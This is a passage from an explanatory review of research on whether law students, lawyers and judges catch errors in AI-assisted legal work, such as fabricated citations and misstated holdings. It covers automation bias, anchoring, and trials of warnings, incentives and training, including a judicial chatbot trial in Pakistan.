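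| | Without the assistant | With the assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defects found | 67 of 89 (75%) | 75 of 89 (84%) |
| Sound items wrongly rejected | 143 of 1,339 (11%) | 76 of 1,339 (6%) |
| Share of rejections that were right | 32% | 50% |

Law students working alone missed about a quarter of the defects, and two out of three of their objections were wrong. The assistant's clearest benefit was fewer false alarms. The gain in detection is less certain, because six of the eight extra defects caught involved the same requirement, comparing the amount requested with the amount in the original complaint.

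Some of the apparent mistakes may not have been mistakes. The researchers counted something as a defect if at least two of the three research assistants who reviewed the case considered it one. The assistants averaged 14 minutes a case, and about a tenth of the time they disagreed on the harder requirements.

### How much the students corrected the assistant

Worledge and colleagues found that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes. But the students also showed overreliance in the strict sense, accepting some wrong recommendations on points that unaided students had judged correctly. This happened in only a few cases per requirement, and the benefit of following good recommendations outweighed it.

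However, human review added little to the assistant's overall accuracy. Averaged over the seven requirements, the assistant alone was right about 92.7% of the time and students using it about 93.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. At these rates, the assistant made about 104 mistakes and the students who used it made about 90. If the students corrected more than half of the assistant's mistakes, fewer than 52 of their 90 errors came from accepting its bad advice. The rest, probably three dozen or more, came from overruling correct advice or from running out of time, since the website marked unfinished items as satisfied.

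A reviewer can catch most of a machine's errors and still barely improve the result if they also reject correct work. This should be less of a problem when checking whether a case exists, because a reviewer who looks up a real case and finds it is unlikely to reject it. It could easily happen when checking holdings, where a reviewer may object to a bold but defensible reading.

The students could correct the assistant quickly because they could open the page containing a quotation and see the passage highlighted. The software also searched the case file for every quotation the model selected and discarded any it could not find. Worledge and colleagues chose this design because earlier research had found that explanations of an AI's reasoning can increase overreliance, but that explanations that let people verify the answer can reduce it. They also cite an experiment with 206 law students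 in which highlighting passages in a legal complaint cut working time by 30%, while AI summaries alone did not reduce it.

Readers of a brief don't have this help and have to look up each case elsewhere. The students' errors were about the contents of debt claims, and nobody asked them to find a fake citation. Their task was most like checking a quotation or a holding, which also requires finding the right page and comparing it with a claim.

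For that kind of work, 75% is a rough guide to how often people with some legal training judge correctly once they look. The students had to answer every question on the checklist, and they knew that some of the claims were defective because the training had included examples. A lawyer who looks up 60% of the citations in a brief and correctly judges 75% of the faulty ones among them would catch only 45% of the brief's faulty citations. Practising lawyers may judge more accurately than students.

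### What a court's own reviewers missed

Worledge and colleagues also checked how well the Superior Court of Los Angeles County had reviewed such claims. Each year the court sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment in debt cases. Court attorneys check the requests before a judge decides, so the results are evidence about practising lawyers. Few defendants would catch a mistake, since only 6% respond to a debt collection case there.

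The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. They found that 4% had major defects that should have prevented judgment, such as a claim filed too late. In 10%, the court should have reduced the amount, and 32% contained errors that the company should have corrected first.

All 188 cases ended in judgment for the company, so these percentages don't show how many bad claims the court stopped. A better measure comes from 92 of the cases (96 in one passage of the paper), which the researchers sampled from all requests regardless of outcome. The court rejected none of them on the requirements in the audit, though six had defects that should have barred judgment.

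Zero detections out of six doesn't establish that the true detection rate is near zero, because a court that normally caught 39% of such defects would still miss six in a row about one time in 20. But even 39% would be well below the students' rates. On defects this serious, the unaided students correctly rejected 8 out of 11, and those with the assistant 9 out of 11.

The students had more time and a better procedure. The researchers estimated from the number of requests and staff hours that the court attorneys averaged about four minutes a case, which left less than 20 seconds for each of the more than a dozen points they had to check. The unaided students took about six minutes a case and had a checklist, which the court's standard procedure lacks. The court may also have applied some requirements more leniently than the auditors did, so some of the defects it let through may not have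 been oversights.

If each lookup takes three minutes, a law clerk with four minutes for a brief could likewise check only one citation and would have to trust the rest. The Los Angeles audit is the only one of these studies that observed professionals doing their normal work. It suggests that results from students with ample time could overstate how many fabricated citations a busy court catches.

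The court and the researchers are planning a year-long trial of the assistant. It would show whether experienced staff use it as well as the students did, and whether they stop checking its quotations after months of finding them correct.

### Images, medical advice and peer review

Experiments outside legal research have measured detection more directly. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) collected 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in everyday disputes, such as damaged cars or spoiled food, and had six AI image generators produce a counterpart to each. When 136 people without legal training tried to tell real from fake, they were right 64.8% of the time. On images from the two best generators, they were right 48.5% and 51.0% of the time, no better than guessing.

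The people in the experiment could judge the photographs only by appearance, like a lawyer who reads a citation without looking it up. The experiment supports the view that unaided readers will notice little wrong with a good fake. The results can't be used to predict how lawyers would do with a case-law database, because people have no equivalent place to look up a photograph of a dented car.

Its comparison between people and machines may be more useful. The four AI models that took the same test never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best generators. The models tended to make the same mistakes as one another, and these were largely unrelated to the mistakes people made. If citation checking works the same way, a lawyer who runs a brief through several AI programs, as the lawyer in *Noland* did, gains much less than if the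 programs made different mistakes. Adding a person who looks up the cases would help more.

In medicine, researchers can measure overreliance by deliberately giving people wrong advice. The mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues is probably more relevant to misrepresented holdings, which, like mammograms, require interpretation, than to invented cases.

The method used by Dratsch and colleagues applies to legal work better than their result does. They knew which suggestions were wrong, so they could calculate how often radiologists resisted them. Schwarcz and colleagues counted only the errors left in the finished work. A legal experiment could combine the two approaches by having lawyers draft with an AI tool set up to insert one fabricated case.

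Peer reviewers would be a closer comparison, because they also read expert writing with references they could look up. But there seems to be no experiment measuring how many planted fake references they catch. Yin's count shows that many hallucinated references got past moderators and journals, but not how many of those readers had tried to look one up.

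## Surveys and studies of judges who use machine advice

Law students are imperfect stand-ins for judges, who have more experience and usually far less time for each case. Researchers have surveyed judges about AI and measured how judges respond to an older kind of machine advice, the risk scores that many American courts use in bail and sentencing. This research gives some idea of how many judges are exposed to fabricated citations through their own use of AI, and of whether judges tend to follow a machine's recommendations, but none of it measures how many fabricated citations judges catch or miss.

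### How many judges use AI

The best figures for the United States come from Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*. In December 2025 they emailed a five-minute questionnaire to a random sample of 502 of 1,738 federal judges. Of the 112 who answered, about 62% had used at least one of 12 listed AI tools in their judicial work, but only 22% used one daily or weekly. More judges had used Westlaw's AI research tools (38%) than ChatGPT (29%).

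Some judges gave inconsistent answers about their own use. When later asked what they used AI for, 51% said they didn't use it in their work. Fifteen of those judges had just reported using one of the listed tools, three of them weekly. Some may not think of a feature inside Westlaw as AI.

Legal research was the most common use, at 30%, followed by reviewing documents, at 15.5%. Only two of the 110 judges who answered this question used AI to draft orders, opinions or other court documents, and three used it to edit them. So if AI brings a fabricated citation into a judge's order, it probably does so during research rather than drafting. Judges reported more research with AI by their staff (40%) than by themselves, and several wrote that they didn't know what their staff did. In the withdrawn New Jersey and Mississippi orders, the staff who had used AI were an intern and a law clerk.

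A third of the judges let their staff use AI, a fifth formally prohibit it, and another 18% discourage it without a formal ban. About a quarter have no official policy. These categories overlap in practice, since one judge who "formally prohibited" AI allowed clerks to use it for research on Westlaw. Only 39% of judges recalled court administrators offering AI training, though about three quarters of those judges had attended.

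The low response rate leaves a lot of room for error. Jaitley and colleagues give a margin of about nine percentage points, but that covers only random sampling error, not the possibility that the 390 judges who didn't reply differ from those who did. The share of sampled judges who had used AI at work would be 14% if none of the 390 had used it and 91% if all of them had. Neither extreme is plausible, but the direction of the bias is unknown. Judges who like AI may have been keener to answer, or judges who use it may have preferred not to say so.

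Bankruptcy judges replied almost twice as often as magistrate judges, the junior federal judges who handle preliminary matters and smaller cases. This seems to have had little effect on the result. Weighting the answers by the real number of judges of each type still gives about 22% for daily or weekly use, although that calculation uses only six appeals judges to represent their whole group.

### What judges say about checking

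Some judges mentioned verifying citations in their comments to Jaitley and colleagues, who had not asked how often judges do this. Several require their staff to verify anything an AI tool produces, and one called citing a hallucinated case "a terminable offense". A few chambers use software to check citations or to spot briefs that AI may have written.

One judge was much less confident about catching fakes in lawyers' filings. This judge had between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at any one time and was "unlikely to uncover hallucinated cases and quotes" unless the opposing lawyer pointed them out. With that many cases, a judge who works 2,000 hours a year has only 22 to 34 minutes a year for each, which is less than it takes to look up the 20 citations in one brief. Clerks do much of the checking, but they also have to divide their time among all these cases. Some opposing lawyers also miss the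 fakes, as in *Noland* and *Nuvola*.

Another judge wanted to use the AI tools on Lexis or Westlaw because they could be trusted "to find real cases". It is safer to trust these tools to cite real cases than to state holdings correctly, which they often failed to do in Magesh and colleagues' test.

In *AI-Curiosity on the Bench*, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen report what 12 British judges, five of them from the UK Supreme Court, said in three one-hour focus groups in 2025. One judge said that judges are "personally responsible for everything that goes out in their name" and so have to check all of it. Another described relying on a judicial assistant for research and an analysis of the cases, "but I will then go to the cases".

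Several of these judges had tested chatbots by asking about cases they knew well. One got an answer that contained made-up citations and summarised the key case as deciding the opposite of what it did. The judge noticed because they already knew the case, and said the answer would otherwise have looked very plausible. Another judge, after a poor experience with Microsoft's Copilot, would not trust it to summarise anything they didn't already know. Judges can recognise bad output on subjects they know, but they would mostly want AI's help with unfamiliar subjects, where they would have to look things up.

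The judges worried that this habit could fade. One feared that people would come to rely on AI descriptions of the source documents and stop reading the documents properly, which is close to what Alimardani calls verification drift.

These judges were mostly senior and had time to write their own judgments. Only one came from the County Court, where caseloads are heavier. American practice differs. Former federal judge Shira Scheindlin told the ABA Journal that most judges discuss a case with a clerk, have the clerk write the first draft and then review it very carefully. But a judge can edit a draft heavily without opening any of the cases it cites. Neither the survey nor the focus groups observed judges at work.

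### Do judges follow risk scores?

Risk scores provide a record of what the machine recommended and what the judge then did, which surveys can't. The Public Safety Assessment, a typical example, uses nine factors, such as a defendant's age and criminal record, to predict whether the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again before trial. The judge sees the score with a recommendation and can disregard it.

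In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review the research on such scores. They found only one randomised trial in real courts, which Ben-Michael, Imai and colleagues analysed. The trial covered 1,891 cases, and judges saw the score in only some of them. When they saw it, they followed its recommendation 70% of the time. But seeing the score did not much change how often they were too lenient with defendants who went on to offend, or too strict with those who would not have.

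The 70% agreement rate doesn't show how often judges deferred to the score. The score is based on much of the same information that judges consider, so they would often have made the recommended decision anyway. If they would have done so in 65% of cases without seeing the score, for example, a rise to 70% would mean the score had made little difference.

Ben-Michael and colleagues also estimated that the recommendations alone would have performed worse than unaided judges, mainly because they called for cash bail too often. Judges who always followed the recommendations would therefore have made more mistakes than unaided judges, but the judges who saw them in the trial did not.

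The trial could still understate how much judges would rely on a score they saw every day. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) sets out a mathematical model in which a judge responds more to a score when more of their cases come with one. The model shows only that this could happen.

In 2003 Virginia introduced a score for use in sentencing, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its recommendations. Judges tended to be more lenient than recommended depending on a defendant's age, marital status and employment, and harsher if the defendant was black. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that always following the score would have led to shorter sentences and less imprisonment, but slightly more reoffending. The score's influence also shrank over the years, which suggests that judges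 did not come to trust it without thinking.

A judge may depart from a score without having examined it carefully. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied 62 bail judges and found that a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overruled it. Nielsen, Swoopes and Glassman, in *Law is vulnerable to AI influence; interface design can help*, put that minority at around 10%. The better judges were less likely to release people accused of violence against an adult, while the worse ones were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict whether someone will offend or miss a court date.

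Some studies have found larger effects. Viljoen and colleagues' meta-analysis of 22 studies linked risk scores to lower odds of incarceration, with an odds ratio of 0.63. If half of a group would have been incarcerated without the scores, that ratio implies about 39% would be with them. But Viljoen and colleagues rated the evidence as weak, and more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

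In these studies, judges often overrule risk scores, but only sometimes with good reason. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest overreliance and should calm fears of automation bias. This seems right so far for risk scores, though the evidence comes from few good studies and almost entirely from American courts. The conclusion should not be extended to citations, because their review deliberately excluded research on AI that finds legal sources or drafts documents.

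The same review describes a 1975 study by Ebbesen and Konecni in which judges said they weighed many factors in setting bail but relied almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. Because those judges deferred to a lawyer, the study is a better parallel for the Georgia judges who signed lawyers' draft orders than any study of software. It is also a reason for caution about judges' descriptions of how they check.

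### Anchoring

Even a judge who rejects a recommendation may be influenced by having seen it. Psychologists call this anchoring, in which people's judgments shift toward a number or answer they saw before making up their own minds.

*Inside the Judicial Mind*, by Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, reports the best-known test on sitting judges. In it, 167 federal magistrate judges read about a badly injured plaintiff and decided how much compensation to award. Some first ruled on a request to dismiss the case on the grounds that it was worth less than $75,000, the minimum for that type of case in federal court. The request had no merit, since the injuries were obviously worth far more. But the judges who ruled on it awarded $882,000 on average, while the others awarded $1,249,000.

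Nielsen and colleagues cite an experiment by Spamann and colleagues in which judges and students decided on a sentence. An arbitrary number, used as an anchor, affected the sentences at least as much as precedent did. Judges who paid as little attention to precedent in a real case would struggle to notice a false one, but people probably read more closely when someone's liberty is at stake.

Officials in real courts have also sometimes made arithmetic mistakes when calculating the sentence recommended by sentencing guidelines. Bushway, Owens and Piehl used these mistakes to study how much the recommendations influenced judges, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list the result as evidence of anchoring. This may be the closest that research on judges comes to a test with planted errors, since a judge could have caught such a mistake by redoing the arithmetic, much as a judge can catch a fake case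 by looking it up.

Anchoring seems more relevant to misrepresented authority than to invented cases. It can't explain why a judge believes that an invented case exists, because there is no estimate for the anchor to shift. But someone who has just read in a brief that an opinion supports a rule may then find that rule in an ambiguous passage. A clerk could guard against this by reading the opinion and writing down what it decided before reading the brief's description of it. That takes longer, so it makes most sense for the few cited cases on which a decision depends.

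### AI drafts with errors in them

No one seems to have run the most informative experiment, which would give judges or their clerks an AI-written draft with planted errors and count how many they correct. The closest is an experiment by Worledge and colleagues, in which law students caught most of an AI assistant's mistakes in debt cases. Law students are reasonable substitutes for clerks, since many become clerks and the Los Angeles court is considering giving clerks this work. But the students reviewed recommendations about a case file, not a draft opinion with citations.

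Trials of AI in working courts have not measured whether judges catch fabricated citations. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 judges in Pakistan to groups with and without an AI assistant. They assessed decisions by the number of appeals and the quality of the writing. A fabricated citation would affect the number of appeals only if a party noticed it and thought an appeal worthwhile.

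According to Bloomberg Government, Judge Xavier Rodriguez in Texas experimented with AI in his chambers using public documents. One of the judges in the federal survey described a clerk who finished a memo and then, out of curiosity, asked an AI tool to write one on the same question. The AI's memo cited 11 cases, 10 of which were fake. The clerk had just researched the question and was testing the tool, so this example doesn't show whether a tired clerk who started from the AI's memo would notice the fake cases.

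The order in which judges decide and draft may matter a great deal. Nielsen and colleagues summarise a study by John Zhuang Liu and Xueyao Li of judges in a court in Shenzhen, China, who decided the outcome first and then asked a language model to write the reasons. Liu and Li argue that errors can easily get through this way, because the model always supports the judge's decision and people tend to overlook mistakes that favour their own side. Judges who chose the outcome themselves could still accept an invented case because it supported their decision. Liu and Li present this as a risk and did not count the errors the judges missed.

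An experiment could test this directly. Researchers would give judges a short case, ask for a provisional decision and then hand them a draft with one invented citation. The draft would support the decision for half of the judges and oppose it for the rest. If 80% caught the fake in an opposing draft but only 60% in a supporting one, a study of about 160 judges would have a good chance of detecting the difference. That is fewer than took part in the study of magistrate judges.

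One of the British judges proposed a different trial, in which half of all judges would work with AI and researchers would compare how often each group's decisions were overturned on appeal. Other judges objected that collecting enough data would take centuries. A trial using planted errors would give results the same afternoon.

### Why a citation is harder to question than a score

A judge who sees a risk score already has enough information to disagree with it. The charges and the criminal record are in the file, the defendant may be in the room, and after years of bail hearings the judge has an opinion about who is dangerous. Overruling the score takes no more work than following it. With a citation, the judge has no comparable information until someone looks up the case.

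People tend to correct fewer of a machine's mistakes when doing so takes even a little more effort, as in the annotation experiment from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A judge's readiness to overrule a score may therefore be weak evidence that the same judge would look up a case.

Risk scores are also wrong often enough for judges to notice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools. Given one defendant who later reoffended or missed court and another who did not, the tools rated the first as riskier between 64% and 73% of the time. Random guessing would do so 50% of the time. A judge who uses such a tool every week soon learns to doubt it, but rarely has reason to doubt a citation.

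Judges may also have more personal reasons to resist a score. Deciding whom to release is the core of a bail judge's job, and some probably resent software that seems to do it for them. Looking up citations, by contrast, is a chore that judges mostly leave to clerks. Judges also know that a score comes from a machine, whereas a fabricated citation usually reaches them in a filing signed by a lawyer.

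All these differences suggest that the bail and sentencing studies make judges look more resistant to fabricated citations than they are. Another difference suggests the opposite, because a doubt about whether a case exists is much easier to settle than a doubt about a score. A judge who doubts a score can never be sure who was right, since nobody knows what a jailed defendant would have done if released.

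A judge may suspect that a brief misrepresents a holding because the law it describes seems wrong, and can then use legal judgement much as with a doubtful score. But the judge has to open the opinion to do so, and may never suspect a false description that fits their own view of the law.

### How strong is the case for automation bias?

The evidence for automation bias in judges is weak, mostly because nobody has tested judges on machine output that contains citations. The studies of risk scores provide evidence against it. The anchoring experiments show that irrelevant information can influence judges, as it does other people, but the anchors did not come from machines. Orders like the one in Vijayawada show that a judge can accept rulings invented by an AI tool, but they don't show that this is common.

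Even judges with no bias towards machines could miss many fabricated citations. The judge with thousands of cases expected to miss them simply because there was no time to look. Warning that judge about automation bias would achieve little, but another clerk, or software that checks every citation in a filing, might help a lot.

Automation bias may be stronger when judges are least sure of the answer. Nielsen and colleagues suggest that judges will turn to language models mostly in hard cases, where the models are more likely to fail and the judges' own uncertainty makes them more likely to rely on the output. Their main example is Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge who had to decide whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He spent hours on the question and found dictionaries unhelpful, then asked chatbots. Newsom wrote openly about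 using them and about the risk of hallucination, so he did not trust them blindly. But most judges who consult a chatbot don't publish an account of it, and judges who confidently overrule a score in bail decisions may be less confident about overruling a chatbot on a question they have already failed to answer.

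## Trials of warnings, training and incentives

Warnings about AI's mistakes, rewards for accuracy or training in how to check might help lawyers and judges catch more fabricated citations. Researchers have tested all three, but mostly on students and paid volunteers, and hardly ever with court citations. Some may lead people to look things up more often, and others may help them judge correctly after looking.

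*Beyond checking* (Wei and Shang, 2026) describes a small study in which some people checked AI-written text but failed to catch its errors. Fifteen students worked on tasks that contained plausible falsehoods written by ChatGPT, and they could use outside sources. Seven got the first task wrong even though they had checked, either by questioning the chatbot again or by looking elsewhere. The sample is too small to estimate a failure rate, but a trial that counted only how many people checked would have recorded all seven as successes.

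### Warnings

The easiest measure to adopt is a label like ChatGPT's, which tells users that it can make mistakes and that they should check important information. Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested this label on 186 fourth-year medical students. The students read three cases that each fitted two diagnoses, and chose one diagnosis per case. They then read an argument for the other diagnosis, supposedly from ChatGPT, and could change their answer. They changed it 15.9% of the time with the label on the screen and 15.3% without it.

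The paper's title overstates its result. Few students in either group followed ChatGPT, so there was little deference for the label to reduce. The margin of error is also wide enough that the label could have roughly halved the share of changed diagnoses or doubled it. The cases were deliberately ambiguous, so a student who changed diagnosis had not necessarily made a mistake.

A more forceful warning can lower people's trust in AI without protecting them from the false information it writes. *Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) compared three measures in two experiments with 1,223 people. A plain disclaimer that AI-generated information may mislead had no effect. A longer forewarning, designed to discredit AI as a source, reduced trust in AI-generated text, but the false text still influenced people's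 reasoning. Debunking the particular claim afterwards worked. In a law office, debunking would mean telling a colleague that a particular case does not exist, which someone can do only after looking it up.

Researchers at Boston University had more success with a warning about specific tasks. According to Scientific American, they told students that ChatGPT tends to summarise academic sources inaccurately and struggles with complex mathematics, then had them use it for related tasks. Students warned about the summaries were significantly more likely to verify them. The warning about mathematics made no significant difference, and few students checked those answers. Some said they already trusted AI's mathematical abilities, and others said the time limit had reduced how much they checked. The researchers had set the limit to imitate a deadline at work.

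Checking a summary against its source is much like checking a holding, so the first result is encouraging. However, the researchers measured whether students checked, and a student who opens the source can still miss the discrepancy. The contrast between the two tasks also suggests that a warning about one kind of error may do little to make people check for another. If a court warns lawyers only about invented cases, they may not compare quotations with the opinions.

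A warning on a chatbot also reaches only the person using it, not the partner, opposing lawyer or clerk who later reads the brief.

### Cash and feedback

Shaw and Nave, of the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, tested whether people defer less to AI when they have something to gain from being right. They used seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the classic puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Participants could consult a version of ChatGPT built into the survey. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time.

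*Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026) introduces the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. In the first experiment, 121 people without an AI assistant solved 45.8% of the puzzles. Another 238 people with the assistant solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its answer about four times out of five.

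A later experiment with 450 people added incentives. Just over half earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after every puzzle whether they had got it right. The others got no bonus or feedback.

| | No bonus or feedback | Cash and feedback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the assistant when it was right | 87.6% | 92.2% |
| Rejected the assistant when it was wrong | 20.0% | 42.3% |
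| Solved the puzzle when the assistant was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Solved the puzzle with no assistant | 42.4% | 64.2% |

The first two rows cover only puzzles on which people consulted the assistant. On these puzzles, cash and feedback more than doubled the rate at which people rejected wrong answers, without making them reject more right ones. In a citation check, that would mean catching more fabricated citations without flagging more real ones. But people with money at stake still accepted 58% of the wrong answers.

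The last two rows are less encouraging, because cash and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general but don't seem to have reduced the harm from a faulty assistant. With both incentives, people solved 64.2% of puzzles on their own but only 45.5% when a faulty assistant was available, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The gap was about 12 points without the incentives. The comparison is rough because each person solved only one puzzle without the assistant.

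Shaw and Nave always gave the cash and the feedback together, so their experiment can't show how much either contributed. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) also tested payment, on questions that the AI model usually got wrong. According to The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, paying people for accuracy raised the share of correct answers from 9% to 16%, compared with 27% for people without AI. It raised the share who admitted that they didn't know from 3% to 8%, compared with 44% without AI. A lawyer who can't find a case needs to be willing to admit that too, which the lawyer in *Mata* was not.

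Lawyers already have much more at stake than 20 cents an answer, since they can lose thousands of dollars and their reputation over a fabricated citation. But they rarely get feedback. A lawyer who files a brief without checking it and hears nothing may conclude that the citations were fine, when perhaps nobody else checked them either. Sophie Nightingale of Lancaster University made the same point about AI users in general to Scientific American: "They don't ever get to the ground truth."

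Shaw and Nave also tested time pressure in an experiment with 485 people. When the assistant was available, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle cut accuracy from 51.9% to 38.9%. But people who consulted the assistant followed its wrong answers about equally often with the limit (72.3%) and without it (74.6%). Time probably matters more for checking citations, because a lawyer can't look up a case in 30 seconds, whereas someone can reject a wrong answer to a puzzle with quick arithmetic.

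### Law students who had learned to verify

Armin Alimardani, who teaches law at the University of Wollongong in Australia, trained students to verify AI output and then examined their work. According to LSJ, the journal of the Law Society of New South Wales, students in an elective course wrote a report on the legal and ethical issues of self-driving vehicles, and Alimardani encouraged them to use AI. In several practical sessions, they wrote prompts, learned to recognise AI's limitations, practised verifying its output and received feedback. Each student also had to submit a note explaining how they had used AI.

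Of the 72 students, 28 agreed to let Alimardani study their assignments. Completely fabricated sources were rare. More often, a student cited a real source for something it did not contain. One wrote that self-driving vehicles could remove up to nine out of ten cars in urban areas. The source gave that figure for shared "TaxiBots" combined with high-capacity public transport in a mid-sized European city. Another student wrote that Caterpillar's driverless trucks had moved more than 5 billion tons of material in 2021–22. The source gave the tonnage but not those dates. The first error is like citing a decision for a rule and leaving out the condition that the court attached to it.

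Alimardani overlooked several of these errors at first and found them only after spending several hours on each assignment, comparing every claim with its source. This is one of the few accounts of an expert reading the same documents twice, first normally and then exhaustively. Alimardani doesn't report how many errors there were or how many the first reading missed, so the account gives no detection rate. But it suggests that an expert reading normally may miss errors, and that checking content carefully can take hours even for a short document.

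### Verification drift

Alimardani attributes the students' errors to verification drift. People begin cautiously because they know that AI makes things up, but as they work with its output, they become overconfident in it and see less need to verify it. The output's authoritative tone and mostly correct surrounding details may contribute. Eventually people may check only whether the text makes sense, which is a poor test because language models are good at producing text that does.

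Alimardani offers this only as "one possible explanation", and the Wollongong study could not have established it. It is plausible, though, and several of the British judges who discussed AI in focus groups feared something similar.

A finished assignment can't show drift on its own, because drift is a change over time and the assignment records a single moment. One student may have checked the first ten sources carefully and then stopped, while another may never have checked any. Both could hand in the same mistake, but only the first would have drifted. A third may have opened every source and misread one, and a fourth may have made the mistake without AI. The students' notes might help separate these cases, though people don't always report accurately how much they relied on AI.

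The study also had no control group of untrained students doing the same assignment, so nobody can tell how many errors, if any, the training prevented. The 28 volunteers may have been more careful than the other 44 students, or more enthusiastic about AI.

Even direct evidence that people check less as they go along would not prove that they had come to trust the AI. They might be tired, or they might have found nothing wrong in the first dozen sources and reasonably concluded that the rest were fine, as in the low-prevalence effect. To separate these explanations, researchers could give lawyers a memo with 40 citations in random order and log which ones they look up. Half of the lawyers would believe that an AI had written the memo, and half that a colleague had. If lookups fell from 80% of the first ten citations to 40% of the last ten in both groups, fatigue or habit would be enough to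 explain the drop. A much steeper fall in the AI group would support Alimardani's idea, particularly if those lawyers also reported growing trust.

An MIT Media Lab study tracked 67 people for four weeks. Those who relied on AI to verify facts became worse at detecting misinformation without AI help, according to MIT's *The consequences of relying on AI for accurate news*. This loss of skill differs from verification drift, which is a loss of caution, and a lawyer could suffer either without the other.

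### Courses that researchers tested more rigorously

There is better evidence that people can learn to check sources, but it comes from schools. In an article reprinted by DLN News (2025), researchers describe an experiment in 12th-grade government classes in Lincoln, Nebraska. Over six hours, students learned to find out who was behind a claim, what expertise they had, and whether they had a conflict of interest. The students' ability to locate good information nearly doubled compared with a control group. The course gave them a procedure to follow, and a legal version could teach people to search for the case, compare the name, then find the passage.

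AI errors can still mislead experts who have had training. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. Each received six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers inserted serious errors into ChatGPT's suggestions for a randomly chosen group, and that group scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning. Because all 44 had taken the course, the trial can't show whether untrained physicians would have done worse. The same limitation applies to the Los Angeles debt study, in which every law student had the same 80 minutes of training.

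A course could reduce checking if it mainly made people feel competent. Wei and Shang cite a survey in which people who understood how language models work reported more fact-checking, while some kinds of confidence in one's own abilities were associated with less. These are correlations between self-reports, so they don't prove that confidence reduces checking. But they are a reason to judge a course by the errors its graduates find rather than by how prepared they feel.

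### Training judges in Pakistan

Mehmood and colleagues ran the largest trial of AI training in any court system, working with Pakistan's judiciary. They built JudgeGPT, a chatbot for trial judges that uses OpenAI's GPT-4 models and searches a collection of 129,235 documents, nearly all of them Pakistani court decisions. For each question, the software retrieves the ten most relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The answer has footnotes that open the source text. They instructed the model to cite only cases from this collection.

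The 1,559 judges fell into three groups. The first group of 1,197 got JudgeGPT and a course on how to use it. The second group of 180 got JudgeGPT and a general course on law and technology. The third group of 182 got only the general course.

The targeted course consisted of six 90-minute evening lectures on Zoom over three weeks, with homework and a final project. The judges learned about bias and hallucinated citations. They then used JudgeGPT for legal research, summaries and drafting, and repeatedly practised checking its output against the sources. The general course also had six lectures and covered research tools, machine learning and the biases of AI, but did not teach judges how to use JudgeGPT in their work.

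Judges who took the targeted course each logged in to the chatbot about 56 times and sent about 212 prompts, compared with 10 logins and 25 prompts for judges given JudgeGPT and the general course. They used a larger share of their prompts to improve or summarise text, and a smaller share to ask open legal questions not tied to a particular law or precedent. The course had warned that the chatbot is prone to hallucinate when answering such questions.

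The design document that Mehmood and colleagues filed in October 2024 shows that the first 979 judges to register all received the targeted course and were randomly assigned only to an earlier or later date. Only the 580 judges who registered afterwards could have been assigned to any of the three groups. The early registrants may have been keener on AI, but Mehmood and colleagues found broadly similar results when they analysed each batch separately, so the increase in use is probably real.

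The trial provides much less evidence on how well the judges checked citations. The researchers looked at the judges' attitudes, their use of JudgeGPT, the number of cases they resolved, appeals and the quality of their writing. They assessed quality by having a language model compare about 4,000 opinions from before and after the training for clarity, presentation of facts and legal reasoning. Two Pakistani lawyers who judged a sample of the same pairs agreed with the model 70.6% of the time. None of this required anyone to look up the cases the judges cited. The design document doesn't include a plan to count fabricated citations, and the published results don't include a count. So the trial shows that training can move judges towards safer uses of AI, but not that it helps them detect fabricated citations.

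Judges who use AI more may also encounter more fabricated citations. The targeted group sent about eight and a half times as many prompts as the group with the general course. If every prompt were equally likely to return a fabricated citation and judges in the general group missed half of them, judges in the targeted group could miss only about 6% without letting more into their opinions. The shift away from open questions makes the real limit less strict, and the footnotes make citations easier to check than with an ordinary chatbot.

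The researchers may already have the material to measure detection, because they have the JudgeGPT chat logs and many of the opinions that the same judges wrote afterwards. Checking the citations in both would show how many fabricated ones the chatbot produced, which court records don't show, and how many of those reached an opinion. The sample would be imperfect, because the judges submitted the opinions themselves as part of the course.

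The trial also can't show whether warnings work, because every group that used JudgeGPT had a warning, the targeted training or both. According to the design document, the group that took the general course had an anti-hallucination warning in JudgeGPT.

### What effective training would contain

No trial has tested a complete course in checking legal citations, so its content has to come from separate pieces of evidence.

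| Element | Evidence | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Warnings that name a specific error | More checking of source summaries, but not of mathematics (Scientific American) | Tested on students; effect on errors caught unknown |
| A fixed procedure for checking a source | Pupils' ability to find good information nearly doubled (DLN News) | Tested in schools |
| Immediate feedback on planted errors | More rejection of wrong answers, in combination with cash (Shaw and Nave) | Tested on puzzles |
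| Enough time | Higher accuracy, but similar deference to AI (Shaw and Nave) | Tested on puzzles |
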